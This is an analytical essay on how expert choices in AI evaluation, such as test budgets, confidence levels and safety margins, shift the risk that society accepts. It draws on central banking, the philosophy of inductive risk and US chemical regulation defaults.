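# How technical choices determine the level of AI risk accepted

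## Political goals, expert methods and the level of AI risk accepted

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested AI models on hacking tasks with a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If a safety rule classifies a model as dangerous when it can solve one of those tasks, the token limit can determine whether the model passes as safe.

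Under a common proposal for governing AI, elected politicians would decide how much risk society accepts, and experts would choose the methods for staying within that limit. This division of labour, the goal-instrument split, keeps value judgements with people whom voters can remove and technical judgements with people who understand the technology. The objection is that the experts' decisions about method, or instrument choices, also affect how much risk society bears. The size of the test budget, the confidence that evaluators demand and the strength of the safeguards can each raise or lower that risk while the stated goal stays the same, an effect referred to here as leakage.

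### The split in central banking

The terms "goal independence" and "instrument independence" come from monetary policy. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), the economists Debelle and Fischer distinguished these two kinds of independence, which had been conflated. A central bank has goal independence if it may decide what monetary policy is for, such as whether steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it may choose how to reach its goals, whoever set them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed the goal and the bank decided how to reach it.

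Debelle and Fischer thought this arrangement was roughly right. Bringing inflation down reduces output, and more drastic corrections reduce it more. They estimated that Germany lost about 3.6% of a year's output for each percentage point that inflation fell in the early 1980s, while the United States lost about 1.8%. They did not want a bank shielded from political pressure to decide alone how much recession to accept for stable prices, because that is not a technical question. There was also some evidence for their view, since inflation across 17 industrialised countries tended to be lower where the law gave the bank a mandate for monetary stability and let it choose its instruments.

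The paper also contains an objection to its own scheme. Debelle and Fischer imagine a bank whose government prescribes even the growth rate of the money supply, so that the bank has no independence of either sort. In a footnote, they acknowledge some ambiguity here, "since technical decisions still have to be made". Such decisions can be important. In 1991 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, faced rising inflation. It could have prevented some of that inflation by pushing short-term interest rates to 15% or so, which would have reduced output, but it chose to go more slowly. Its mandate was to protect the value of the currency, but this did not determine how fast it should act.

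Debelle, who had helped draw the distinction between goals and instruments, still defended it in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* in 2017, when he was deputy governor of Australia's central bank. He pointed out that unelected officials in many fields carry out goals that politicians set. But he allowed that the years after the 2008 financial crisis had strained the distinction. Central banks had turned to unconventional measures such as large asset purchases, which may work largely by raising the prices of houses and other assets, and so may favour the people who own them. He conceded that if the instruments now have larger effects on who gains and who loses, which is more or less leakage, that can compromise the legitimacy of leaving them to the bank.

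Letting a central bank choose its own instruments is still defensible because the public can hold the bank accountable. Debelle observed that an inflation target gives the public a benchmark for judging the bank in close to real time. The bank's choice of instrument does not change how statisticians measure prices, so the bank cannot easily hide a missed target. The chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to check. No monthly statistic measures it, and outsiders learn about it mainly through tests and models designed by the same experts who choose the instruments.

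### Why the split appeals to those who would regulate AI

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes central banks as the most developed institutional model for delegating authority to people who know more than their overseers. It takes its conditions for legitimate delegation from Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, who requires a clear but limited mandate, transparency, and explicit constraints on scope.

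In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark describe two problems that motivate separating political goals from expert methods in AI regulation. They see a "technical deficit", because legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, and a "democratic deficit", because relying on industry for technical standards leaves value-laden decisions to private actors. They propose a market of government-licensed private regulators, which must achieve outcomes set by government. This split is attractive because it would fix both deficits at once, if goals and methods really can be separated.

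By the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies each wanted some kind of expert body. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency modelled on the one that regulates American aviation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured an international forum resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred something like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues for the FINRA model on practical grounds. Industry insiders can write rules faster and more expertly than a government agency; the body could pay engineers around $1 million a year, which the civil service cannot; and a board that the president cannot dismiss would have some insulation from party politics. An essay from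 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a similar scheme as dividing responsibility "according to institutional competence", with technical experts running the evaluations and a federal agency making the final decision when it could keep a model off the market.

These schemes are less clear about who sets the goal. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis would have the standards body choose the benchmarks, their thresholds and the assessment protocols, but he does not propose that Congress or anyone else first set an acceptable level of risk. Thomas would let the supervising agency approve, reject and sometimes edit the body's rules, which is a real check, but the body's technical staff would still write the drafts. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recognize that someone must define "safe" and "tested",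 but they treat this mainly as a matter of funding and independence, and would bar industry money from the process. Defining "safe" means deciding how much risk to accept, and a body that takes no industry money would still have to make that decision.

### Risk, tolerance and thresholds

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with the broader definition in general management standards, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include good outcomes. The safety definition is the relevant one for limits on harm to the public.

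A risk tolerance is the amount of risk, in probability and severity, that a decision-maker is willing to accept. It can be implicit, since a company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not anyone there has quantified it.

A risk threshold sets the limit on risk directly, as a probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

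Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. It stands in for a risk threshold because evaluators can test what a model does far more easily than they can estimate the harm that will follow. Koessler and colleagues, who regard AI risk estimates as still highly unreliable, recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Participants at a workshop that AISI held with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, found it difficult to translate risk thresholds into capability thresholds, and uncertainty about how to do it had led to diverse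 approaches. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records that participants also warned that putting a number on a threshold can conceal the value judgement behind it.

### From a stated tolerance to a release decision

Standard risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone measures the risk. Suppose a legislature sets such a criterion by declaring that releasing a model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. The figures that follow are invented, but they are related in the usual way.

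The experts begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and how much the AI would help. They choose which attackers and routes to consider, and they choose the probabilities largely by judgement because nobody has good data on events this rare. If they conclude that a model able to break into a corporate network on its own would raise the yearly chance of such an attack from 1% to 5%, the increase of four percentage points is well over the limit.

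They then turn this conclusion into a capability threshold, which requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a corporate network unaided. In doing so, they choose how much ability triggers the safeguards. A model that can do everything except the last step might already be worth more than one point to a skilled gang, but a threshold set at full autonomy would not require extra safeguards for it.

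Evaluators next choose tasks to represent the ability and decide how much elicitation to attempt, meaning how hard to try to bring out the most the model can do through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. The British results indicate that the computing budget alone can change the conclusion.

Experts must decide how many successes in a test show that a model has an ability, for example whether breaking in on three of twenty attempts is enough. They also decide how confident they must be before they call the model safe or dangerous. They could call a dangerous model safe or a safe model dangerous, and philosophers of science call the danger of such errors inductive risk.

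Because the measurement may be off, evaluators may leave a safety margin between the measured result and the limit, for example by triggering the safeguards when the model succeeds at an easier task. They also choose the width of the margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous models through but delays more harmless ones.

A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards: training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts for misuse, and protecting the model from theft. To reduce the added risk from four points to one, the safeguards must remove three quarters of it. Experts decide what evidence would show that the safeguards achieve this, such as how long hired attackers must try and fail to bypass them.

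The risk that remains after safeguards is the residual risk, and the release decision depends on whether it is within the tolerance. Experts decide how to estimate the residual risk and how much uncertainty in the estimate to accept. If the safeguards actually remove only half of the added risk, the residual risk is two points, double what the legislature allowed. If testing on a small budget missed the ability and the model was released without safeguards, the residual risk is four points. If the threat modellers had put the chance of an attack with the model's help at 2% instead of 5%, the estimated added risk would have been exactly one point, and the model would have needed no safeguards. The legislature's wording is the same in all of these cases, and the company can report in good faith that it has complied.

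An engineer's mistaken estimate does not change the limit a legislature has set, but the amount of error is partly a matter of choice. More testing, a stricter rule for interpreting the results and a wider safety margin all reduce the chance of releasing a dangerous model, but they also cost money and delay the release. Whoever decides how far to take these measures therefore also decides how much of that chance remains.

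### Who sets the tolerance now

Unlike the legislature in this example, almost no elected body has set a numerical tolerance for risk from frontier AI. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies undertook to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", but they could define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. Koessler and colleagues, writing that year, found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The closest they found was Google's 2018 promise that, where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". They called this a very vague risk threshold. They regarded regulators as the most legitimate actors to define such limits.

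The most recent American arrangement keeps both roles with the companies. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. None of the four sets a limit on risk. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. In December the companies accepted deadlines for carrying it out, including 31 January 2027 for "minimum internal standards" for the technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor can then say whether a company's controls work as intended, but the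 accord gives the auditor no public figure for how much risk those controls should leave.

Companies now set the goal and choose the methods, and they usually don't state the goal as a number. This makes leakage harder to see, because people can challenge a method for allowing more risk than the company tolerates only if that tolerance is on record.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that experts' methods determine how much AI risk society accepts. Experts have so much latitude across the chain of technical choices that a legislature could tighten or relax its risk limit without much effect on which models are released. If that is right, politicians who want to control the risk must legislate about test budgets and confidence levels, or accept that they do not control it. The weak form is that methods shift the accepted risk within bounds still set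 by the stated goal. Experts then have real influence, perhaps more than anyone has admitted, but a strict goal and a lax one still lead to different decisions, and disclosure or outside review might keep the influence in check.

Both forms predict that there will be a value judgement somewhere in the methods, so finding one does not settle which form is true. The size of the effect matters more, relative to the range over which politicians might disagree. The two British nuclear limits are a factor of 100 apart. A parliament choosing between them would still be deciding something if instrument choices could move the accepted risk by a factor of two, but very little if they could move it by a factor of 1,000. It also matters whether the choices tend to err in the same direction, because several modest shifts towards leniency multiply, while a generous margin at one link can make up for a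 weak test at another.

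## Why judging evidence sufficient requires a value judgement

Suppose a factory tests samples from a batch of medicine and a batch of belt buckles, and the results make it 95% probable that each batch is sound. Most people would ship the buckles, but few would ship the medicine if there were a 5% chance that it contained a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so the decisions must differ because being wrong about the medicine would be much worse.

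Philosophers call the reasoning behind this example the argument from inductive risk. If the argument is sound, evaluators who declare an AI model safe enough to release also rely on some view of how bad a mistake would be. The goal-instrument split then depends on whose view they rely on.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its classic form. Other philosophers had already pointed out that scientists choose their topics according to what they value, and that they have ordinary human biases. Defenders of value-free science could reply that choosing a topic comes before the scientific work, and that good scientists try to suppress their biases. Rudner thought the older arguments were too weak, and he looked for a value judgement inside scientific reasoning itself. His argument runs as follows:

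1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, in their role as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

The medicine and the belt buckles are Rudner's examples, though the 95% figure was invented for this report. He found the same decision in statistics, where researchers choose a significance level before they run a test. At the 5% level, they accept a false alarm in one of every twenty tests where there is nothing to find. Rudner quoted a textbook that listed 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and said there was "nothing sacred" about them. He also wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had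 to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis involves an ethical judgement whether or not scientists notice it, and that those who make it without noticing have lost control of part of their method. He left the question of whether scientists consciously weigh the ethics of each result to sociologists and psychologists.

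### Reporting probabilities instead of conclusions

One can avoid the conclusion by denying the first premise. The factory's chemist could report that the medicine is 95% likely to be safe and let somebody else decide whether to ship it. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) defends this view using the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician might want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet might want to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence could be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give the wrong answer for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for the monkey. The problem is worse for a law of physics, which people use in many decisions where the consequences of error differ.

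Jeffrey argues that scientists should supply probabilities, and that the people who must act should combine them with their own values. This division is close to the goal-instrument split. He imagines a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the case for skating outweighs the case against by 4 to 1. If the soaking were five times as bad, the case against would win by 5 to 4, even though the probabilities are the same. In a decision about releasing an AI model, the values to be supplied are how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad it would be to delay a safe one needlessly.

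Rudner had anticipated this reply in 1953. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 95% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 95%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he admitted that this was one of the strongest objections to his view, and that the difficulties he had listed "may be fatal" to it. One of them was that physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities.

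The rejoinder seems weak as a claim about belief, because a skater can be wary of the ice without first accepting a proposition about exactly how wary to be. The rejoinder works better when applied to a published number. A chemist who writes "95%" on a certificate has chosen how to sample the batch, which statistical model to use and when to stop checking. Other reasonable choices might have given 90% or 99%, and readers will act on the figure, so the chemist had to decide that it was reliable enough for its likely use. Even so, reporting a probability leaves much more of the decision to the user than a certificate marked only "safe".

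### Judgements made before the conclusion

Rudner and Jeffrey argued mainly about the end of an inquiry, when the evidence has been collected and someone must draw a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take the same kind of risk much earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and pick a model to interpret them.

Her main case is research on dioxins, toxic pollutants that cause cancer in laboratory animals. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave female rats daily doses for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Other pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. Of the 50 rats given the middle dose, 20 had tumours according to the first reading, 27 according to the second and 9 according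 to the third. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel could not agree on how to classify some growths, so they took a majority vote. The more doubtful growths a pathologist counts as cancerous, the more dangerous dioxin will look.

Part of this difference cancels out, because the pathologists who found more tumours in the dosed rats also found more in the undosed ones. At the middle dose, the tumour rate exceeded the rate in undosed rats by about 30, 35 and 16 percentage points in the three readings. All three readings showed a statistically significant increase, so the pathologists' judgement changed the size of the apparent danger by a factor of about two, but not whether there was one. This mattered, since Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading. Hiding which rats had received which dose can prevent a bias towards one group, but it could not fully work here because the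 livers at the higher doses showed signs of poisoning that an experienced pathologist could recognise.

The choice of model may have had a larger effect. At the lowest dose the rats had no significant increase in tumours, but with 50 rats per dose the study could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred animals, a rate equivalent to 10,000 cancers in a population of a million. The results were therefore compatible with both a threshold below which dioxin is harmless and a risk that shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not, such as the United States. The two British nuclear limits also differ by a factor of 100. The comparison is rough, because dioxin levels are not the same as risks and the countries may have differed in other ways, but it suggests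 that a choice of model can matter as much as a choice between political goals.

More evidence would reduce both kinds of error, but collecting it costs money. A two-year study of only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

These cases of leakage weaken Jeffrey's proposal. By the time a regulator receives a probability, the pathologists have already dealt with the doubtful slides and the toxicologists have chosen a model. Douglas argues that public decision-makers cannot weigh risks they never learn about, so the scientists have to weigh them.

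She also limits her argument. Values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but wanting a hypothesis to be true is never a reason to believe it. Scientists gain little by considering the consequences of being wrong when the chance of error is negligible. They can also ignore social consequences when a mistake would affect nothing outside the research, as in her example of the physics of atom beams.

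### Hedged statements and coarse reports

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists should not let moral or political values affect how they justify their findings. Betz's motive is the democratic one behind the goal-instrument split. He grants that scientists who must give plain answers under uncertainty have to make choices that neither evidence nor logic can settle, but he denies that they must give plain answers. They can report a range, run several models or state a result as conditional on an assumption. In the dioxin case, the pathologists could have reported all three tumour counts, and the toxicologists could have given results both with and without a threshold.

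A hedged statement can still be wrong, so someone must judge that its estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz quotes this reply from Douglas's 2009 book, which adds that deciding the remaining doubt is unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns. For instance, it is hard to deny that dioxin might cause cancer at low doses. His practical model is the guidance for authors of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, which distinguishes six levels of understanding and tells authors to make more precise statements only as their understanding improves. Where they understand a process poorly, they can report that.

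Scientists can make the risk of error very small by hedging enough, but their reports then become less informative. Hearing that low doses of dioxin might cause cancer is of some use to a regulator who must set a limit, since a cautious regulator may plan for the worst case. But somebody must still turn the hedged statement into a numerical limit. Scientists must also decide how far to hedge, weighing the value of a more informative report against the danger of a mistaken one. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue more generally that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

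Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, but thinks they should still come as close to the ideal as they can. Dressel's *Inductive risk* likewise defines the ideal as avoiding significant value judgements of this kind "as much as possible". If the ideal is a matter of degree, finding a few value judgements in a safety assessment does not refute it.

Scientific advisers often cannot choose how much to hedge, because the institution they advise prescribes the form of the answer. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion on this basis. The IPCC, for example, expresses probabilities in standard phrases, and "likely" means at least 66%. An IPCC author who thinks the probability is somewhere between 60% and 75% must decide whether to use the word. Using it may overstate the danger and avoiding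 it may understate it, and the climate data cannot determine which mistake is worse. AI companies' safety policies usually require an even coarser answer, since evaluators must say whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

Steele also strengthens Rudner's rejoinder about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. A scientist can privately be 70% confident of something without affecting anyone else. Once the scientist publishes that figure, other people may rely on it, so it matters whether the figure is too high or too low.

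### Whether social values belong in the standard of evidence

The philosopher Brown notes that most, but not all, specialists reject the value-free ideal. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) are among those who disagree with the majority. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, they divide the argument from inductive risk into two premises and dispute both. The first is that science's own standards cannot determine, without being arbitrary, how much evidence is enough. The second is that it is legitimate to use social values to decide this.

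Against the first premise, Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that scientific knowledge can be fallible without its standards being arbitrary. A significance test helps researchers decide whether a pattern in the data is real. They accept a theory only later, after several kinds of evidence have ruled out the alternatives. Scientists may disagree in the meantime, but Uygun Tunç and Tunç see good reasons to expect them to reach consensus eventually. Against the second premise, they argue that social values cannot solve a problem that evidence has failed to solve. Admitting them would encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder to reach, because disagreements about values are harder to settle rationally.

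This is a strong reply if the question is whether dioxin causes cancer at low doses. Researchers can investigate that for decades, and their view of the chemical industry should not affect the answer. But a regulator has to set a limit before they finish, and waiting also exposes people to whatever risk there is. The regulator can use a value judgement to decide what to do in the meantime without treating it as an answer to the scientific question. Uygun Tunç and Tunç accept that a narrower version of the argument may be a problem for scientific policy advice, and possibly for science done quickly. Tests of an AI model before its release often have both features, because they inform a decision about public safety and the company is waiting to launch. The argument may therefore apply to the people who run those tests even if it fails as an account of all scientific knowledge.

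### Whose values the experts must use

Rudner wrote that a mistake about a toxic drug would be grave "by our moral standards", but he did not say whose standards these were. His premises imply that some view of the stakes must determine how much evidence is enough. To conclude that this must be the scientist's own view, he would also need the premise that nobody else can supply the judgement when the scientist needs it.

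In the case of the medicine, someone other than the chemist can make the value judgement. Suppose a law lets a laboratory approve a batch only if the chance of a lethal dose is below one in a million. A chemist can apply this rule equally well whether they think it too strict or too lax. The decision to approve the batch still depends on a value judgement, but the legislature has made it. Such a law reverses Jeffrey's division of labour, because the chemist applies a standard set by politicians instead of giving them a probability.

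Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, gives several examples of people who draw conclusions without using their own values. A hospital technician who prepares blood results follows standard procedures and may know nothing about how their designers balanced false alarms against missed illnesses. That balance may reflect the priorities of an institution, or of experts who settled the matter long ago under different circumstances. It may also reflect nobody's values, for example when a programmer cuts corners to meet a deadline and other people keep using the software.

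This is only partly reassuring for democratic control. Removing the experts' own values does not replace them with the voters' values, and a laboratory that uses a 5% significance level out of habit has not consulted anyone about it. Where no rule or habit applies, a scientist's personal situation may influence the decision. Magnus discusses Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. The evidence was ambiguous, his colleagues were unconvinced and his research funding was running out. He swallowed a vial of the bacteria, fell ill and later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Magnus thinks that Marshall's personal stakes led him to see more promise in the hypothesis than his colleagues did. Marshall took the risk himself. An evaluator whose employer hopes to release an AI model also has personal stakes, but the public would bear much of the harm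 from a mistake.

Politicians could try to make these value judgements themselves. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, argues that society should make such choices. He suggests that advisers state the values behind their advice as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several sets of policies that serve different goals. This is feasible when officials can foresee and describe the choice, such as which confidence level to require or which of two models of dioxin's effects to use. It is harder for the doubtful liver slides. A legislature could tell pathologists to count every doubtful growth as a tumour, but the pathologists would still have to decide which growths were doubtful.

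Even a well-informed legislature could not list all the choices in advance. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, points out that someone can almost always make a reasonable technical case for a different method, more data or another explanation. Interested parties with enough money and connections can usually find a qualified expert to make that case. Hicks criticises both scientists and policymakers for pretending that all consideration of consequences can be left to politics.

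The argument from inductive risk therefore does not by itself defeat the goal-instrument split. Politicians can keep control of the accepted risk to the extent that they decide the important trade-offs themselves, or at least tell the experts which kind of error to avoid and how much to give up to avoid it. To do that, they must know that a trade-off exists. For example, a regulator who reads only that 9 of 50 rats had tumours does not know that another pathologist counted 27.

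## Default assumptions in US chemical regulation

For more than forty years, US regulators of toxic chemicals have tried to make the trade-offs in their methods visible. They publish the standard assumptions, or defaults, that they use where scientific evidence is lacking, so that anyone can challenge them. This is the best-documented attempt to separate scientific assessment from political decisions.

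### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, federal decisions about saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde in home insulation had led to bitter disputes, and some critics feared that agencies were letting policy distort the science. One proposed reform was to move risk assessment from the agencies to a separate scientific body. Congress ordered a study of the idea. The National Research Council, the branch of the National Academies that advises the government on science, published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book.

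Its committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how exposure to a hazard affects health, from risk management, which weighs those estimates against economic, social and political concerns and decides what to do. It recommended that agencies keep the two apart in concept by stating the findings and judgements in an assessment separately from the reasons for choosing a regulation. But it advised against moving assessors to a separate organisation, because they would not have better data there and would respond more slowly to regulators' needs.

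The committee also explained why assessment could never be purely scientific. It listed the points in a cancer assessment where the data are inadequate and the assessor must choose among several plausible assumptions, including 25 in deciding whether a chemical causes cancer and 13 in working out how the risk changes with the dose. For example, assessors must decide whether benign tumours count as evidence, and whether to rely on the most sensitive strain of rat. The committee concluded that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of these choices, which is close to philosophers' argument from inductive risk.

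An assessor could therefore pick cautious assumptions for chemicals the agency wanted to restrict and lenient ones for chemicals it wanted to leave alone. To prevent this, the committee recommended that all federal agencies follow common guidelines that settled the choices in advance. An assessor could still depart from a guideline if evidence about a particular chemical justified it. The committee also asked Congress to create an expert board to draft the guidelines and state the policy consequences of each option. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later wrote that it had integrated the Red Book's principles into its practice.

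### Tenfold factors and straight lines

For harms other than cancer, toxicologists usually assume that a chemical does no damage below some threshold dose. They look for the highest dose at which test animals show no harm, then divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is a reference dose, an amount that people could probably take in every day for life without appreciable harm.

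A hypothetical chemical damages rats' livers at high doses but has no visible effect at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing that dose by ten twice gives a reference dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day, so a 70-kilogram adult could take in up to 0.7 milligrams a day. If good evidence showed that people were no more sensitive to the chemical than rats, a toxicologist might drop one of the factors of ten, which would make the limit ten times higher.

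Toxicologists have used this hundredfold margin since the 1950s. It is a convention, and the calculation does not estimate the probability of harm at the reference dose. A legislature that wanted to keep the risk of liver damage below one in 100,000 could not tell from the calculation whether 0.01 milligrams was low enough.

For cancer, assessors usually assume by default that even a tiny dose adds some risk. They draw a straight line from the tumour rate at high doses down to zero added risk at zero dose, and read off the risk at the low doses people encounter. They can then compare this probability with a numerical limit.

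Suppose a statute says that a chemical may add no more than one in a million to anyone's lifetime risk of cancer. In tests, a chemical causes tumours in an extra 10% of rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, but in no extra rats at 1 milligram. If risk is assumed to rise in a straight line from zero dose, and differences between rats and people are ignored, each milligram adds one percentage point of risk, so the highest legal dose is 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram per day. An assessor who believes that the chemical causes cancer only above a threshold would start from the 1 milligram dose that had no effect, divide by 100 and permit 0.01 milligrams.

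Both assessors have applied the same statute, but one permits 100 times as much of the chemical as the other. If the straight line is correct but the regulator has assumed a threshold, people exposed at the legal limit face a risk of one in 10,000. The rat experiment can't show which assumption is correct because, as in the dioxin study, a group of 50 is too small to reveal the extra 1% of tumours that the straight line predicts at 1 milligram.

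Estimates for real chemicals can differ by this much even when nobody assumes a threshold. The National Research Council described an earlier study in which experts used three models to estimate how much of a carcinogenic nitrosamine would cause cancer in one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the highest was 90 times the lowest. Assessors must also convert animal doses into human doses, and the choice of method could change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35.

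### The margin that Congress set

In 1996 Congress set one of these factors itself, when the Food Quality Protection Act added a third tenfold factor to protect infants and children from pesticides in food. This was one of a set of provisions based on advice from the National Academy of Sciences, according to EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*. The extra factor accounts for possible harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. If the invented chemical were a pesticide, its limit for children would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, and a 15-kilogram child's daily limit would fall from 0.15 to 0.015 milligrams.

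Congress also decided who must produce the evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, EPA may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show it would be safe for children. Without such data, the stricter limit applies, so a manufacturer that wants a looser one has a reason to pay for the research.

Congress still left important decisions to experts. The children's factor is mandatory only for harms that have a threshold, and EPA decides whether it can identify one. EPA also judges whether the data are reliable. Congress did not fix the two older factors, but told EPA to consider the safety factors that qualified experts generally recognise as appropriate. It also did not put a number on the basic standard, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The law makes an exception for certain pesticides that protect consumers from a greater danger or prevent a serious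 disruption of the food supply. For harms without a threshold, such as most cancers, the exception allows up to twice the lifetime risk permitted under the basic standard, but Congress did not say how much risk that standard permits.

In 2004 New York, California, Connecticut and Massachusetts petitioned EPA to change or revoke its residue limits for five pesticides. They argued that EPA had to apply the extra tenfold factor for children and that the limits would fail the legal standard once it did. EPA denied the petition in part in 2006.

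### Caution that multiplies

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser, two Harvard professors of public policy, criticised the defaults as too cautious. They argued that EPA's assessors resolved one uncertainty after another in favour of the higher estimate of risk, and that the effects of these decisions multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor uses twice the expected value of each, the final estimate is 32 times the expected risk. They still supported separating assessment from management, which they thought protected scientists from political pressure and politicians from policy choices disguised as science.

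A regulator who used that estimate to enforce a limit of one in a million would hold the expected risk to about one in 32 million. This is leakage towards strictness. Each doubling looks reasonable by itself, and the regulator might have approved of the stricter limit, but nobody has decided on it.

Real ranges were sometimes much wider. When decision analysts estimated the risk from perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, using just two alternative values for each of three factors, their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that EPA's standard procedure would choose the most cautious value for each factor and so arrive at the top of such a range. The agency's political leaders would usually hear only this "plausible upper bound", not the most likely figure. Smaller decisions also affected the estimates. Two EPA analysts thought the agency's estimate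 for benzene was four times too high, and a physician working for industry thought it was ten times too high, although all of them used the same basic model and data.

Assessors can rank two dangers wrongly because they overstate risks by different amounts, and most where they know least. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined a chemical that is twice as dangerous as its substitute. If assessors overstate the chemical's risk by a factor of two and the substitute's by a factor of ten, the substitute will look two and a half times as dangerous as the chemical. Banning the substitute would then push people towards the more dangerous chemical.

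They wanted assessors to report several risk estimates, with a probability for each, and politicians to use the probability-weighted average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, or a fifth of the cautious estimate. Politicians who thought cancer especially terrible could then spend more on preventing it without anyone exaggerating the danger.

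This is Jeffrey's division of labour again, and it works well if experts can agree on the probabilities. When they disagree about a threshold, they may have little evidence on which to base those probabilities. For the invented chemical at 0.01 milligrams, an assessor who gives the straight line a 50% chance of being right would report an expected risk of 5 in 100,000, while one who gives it a 5% chance would report a tenth of that. The proposal would still be an improvement, because a politician could see the probability and ask where it came from.

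### The Council's later reports

The National Research Council returned to the subject in 1994 with *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*. It asked for a set of principles underlying the defaults, because without them neither EPA nor the public could judge whether the defaults were wise. It also raised the problem of "missing defaults", where EPA needs an assumption but has not adopted one.

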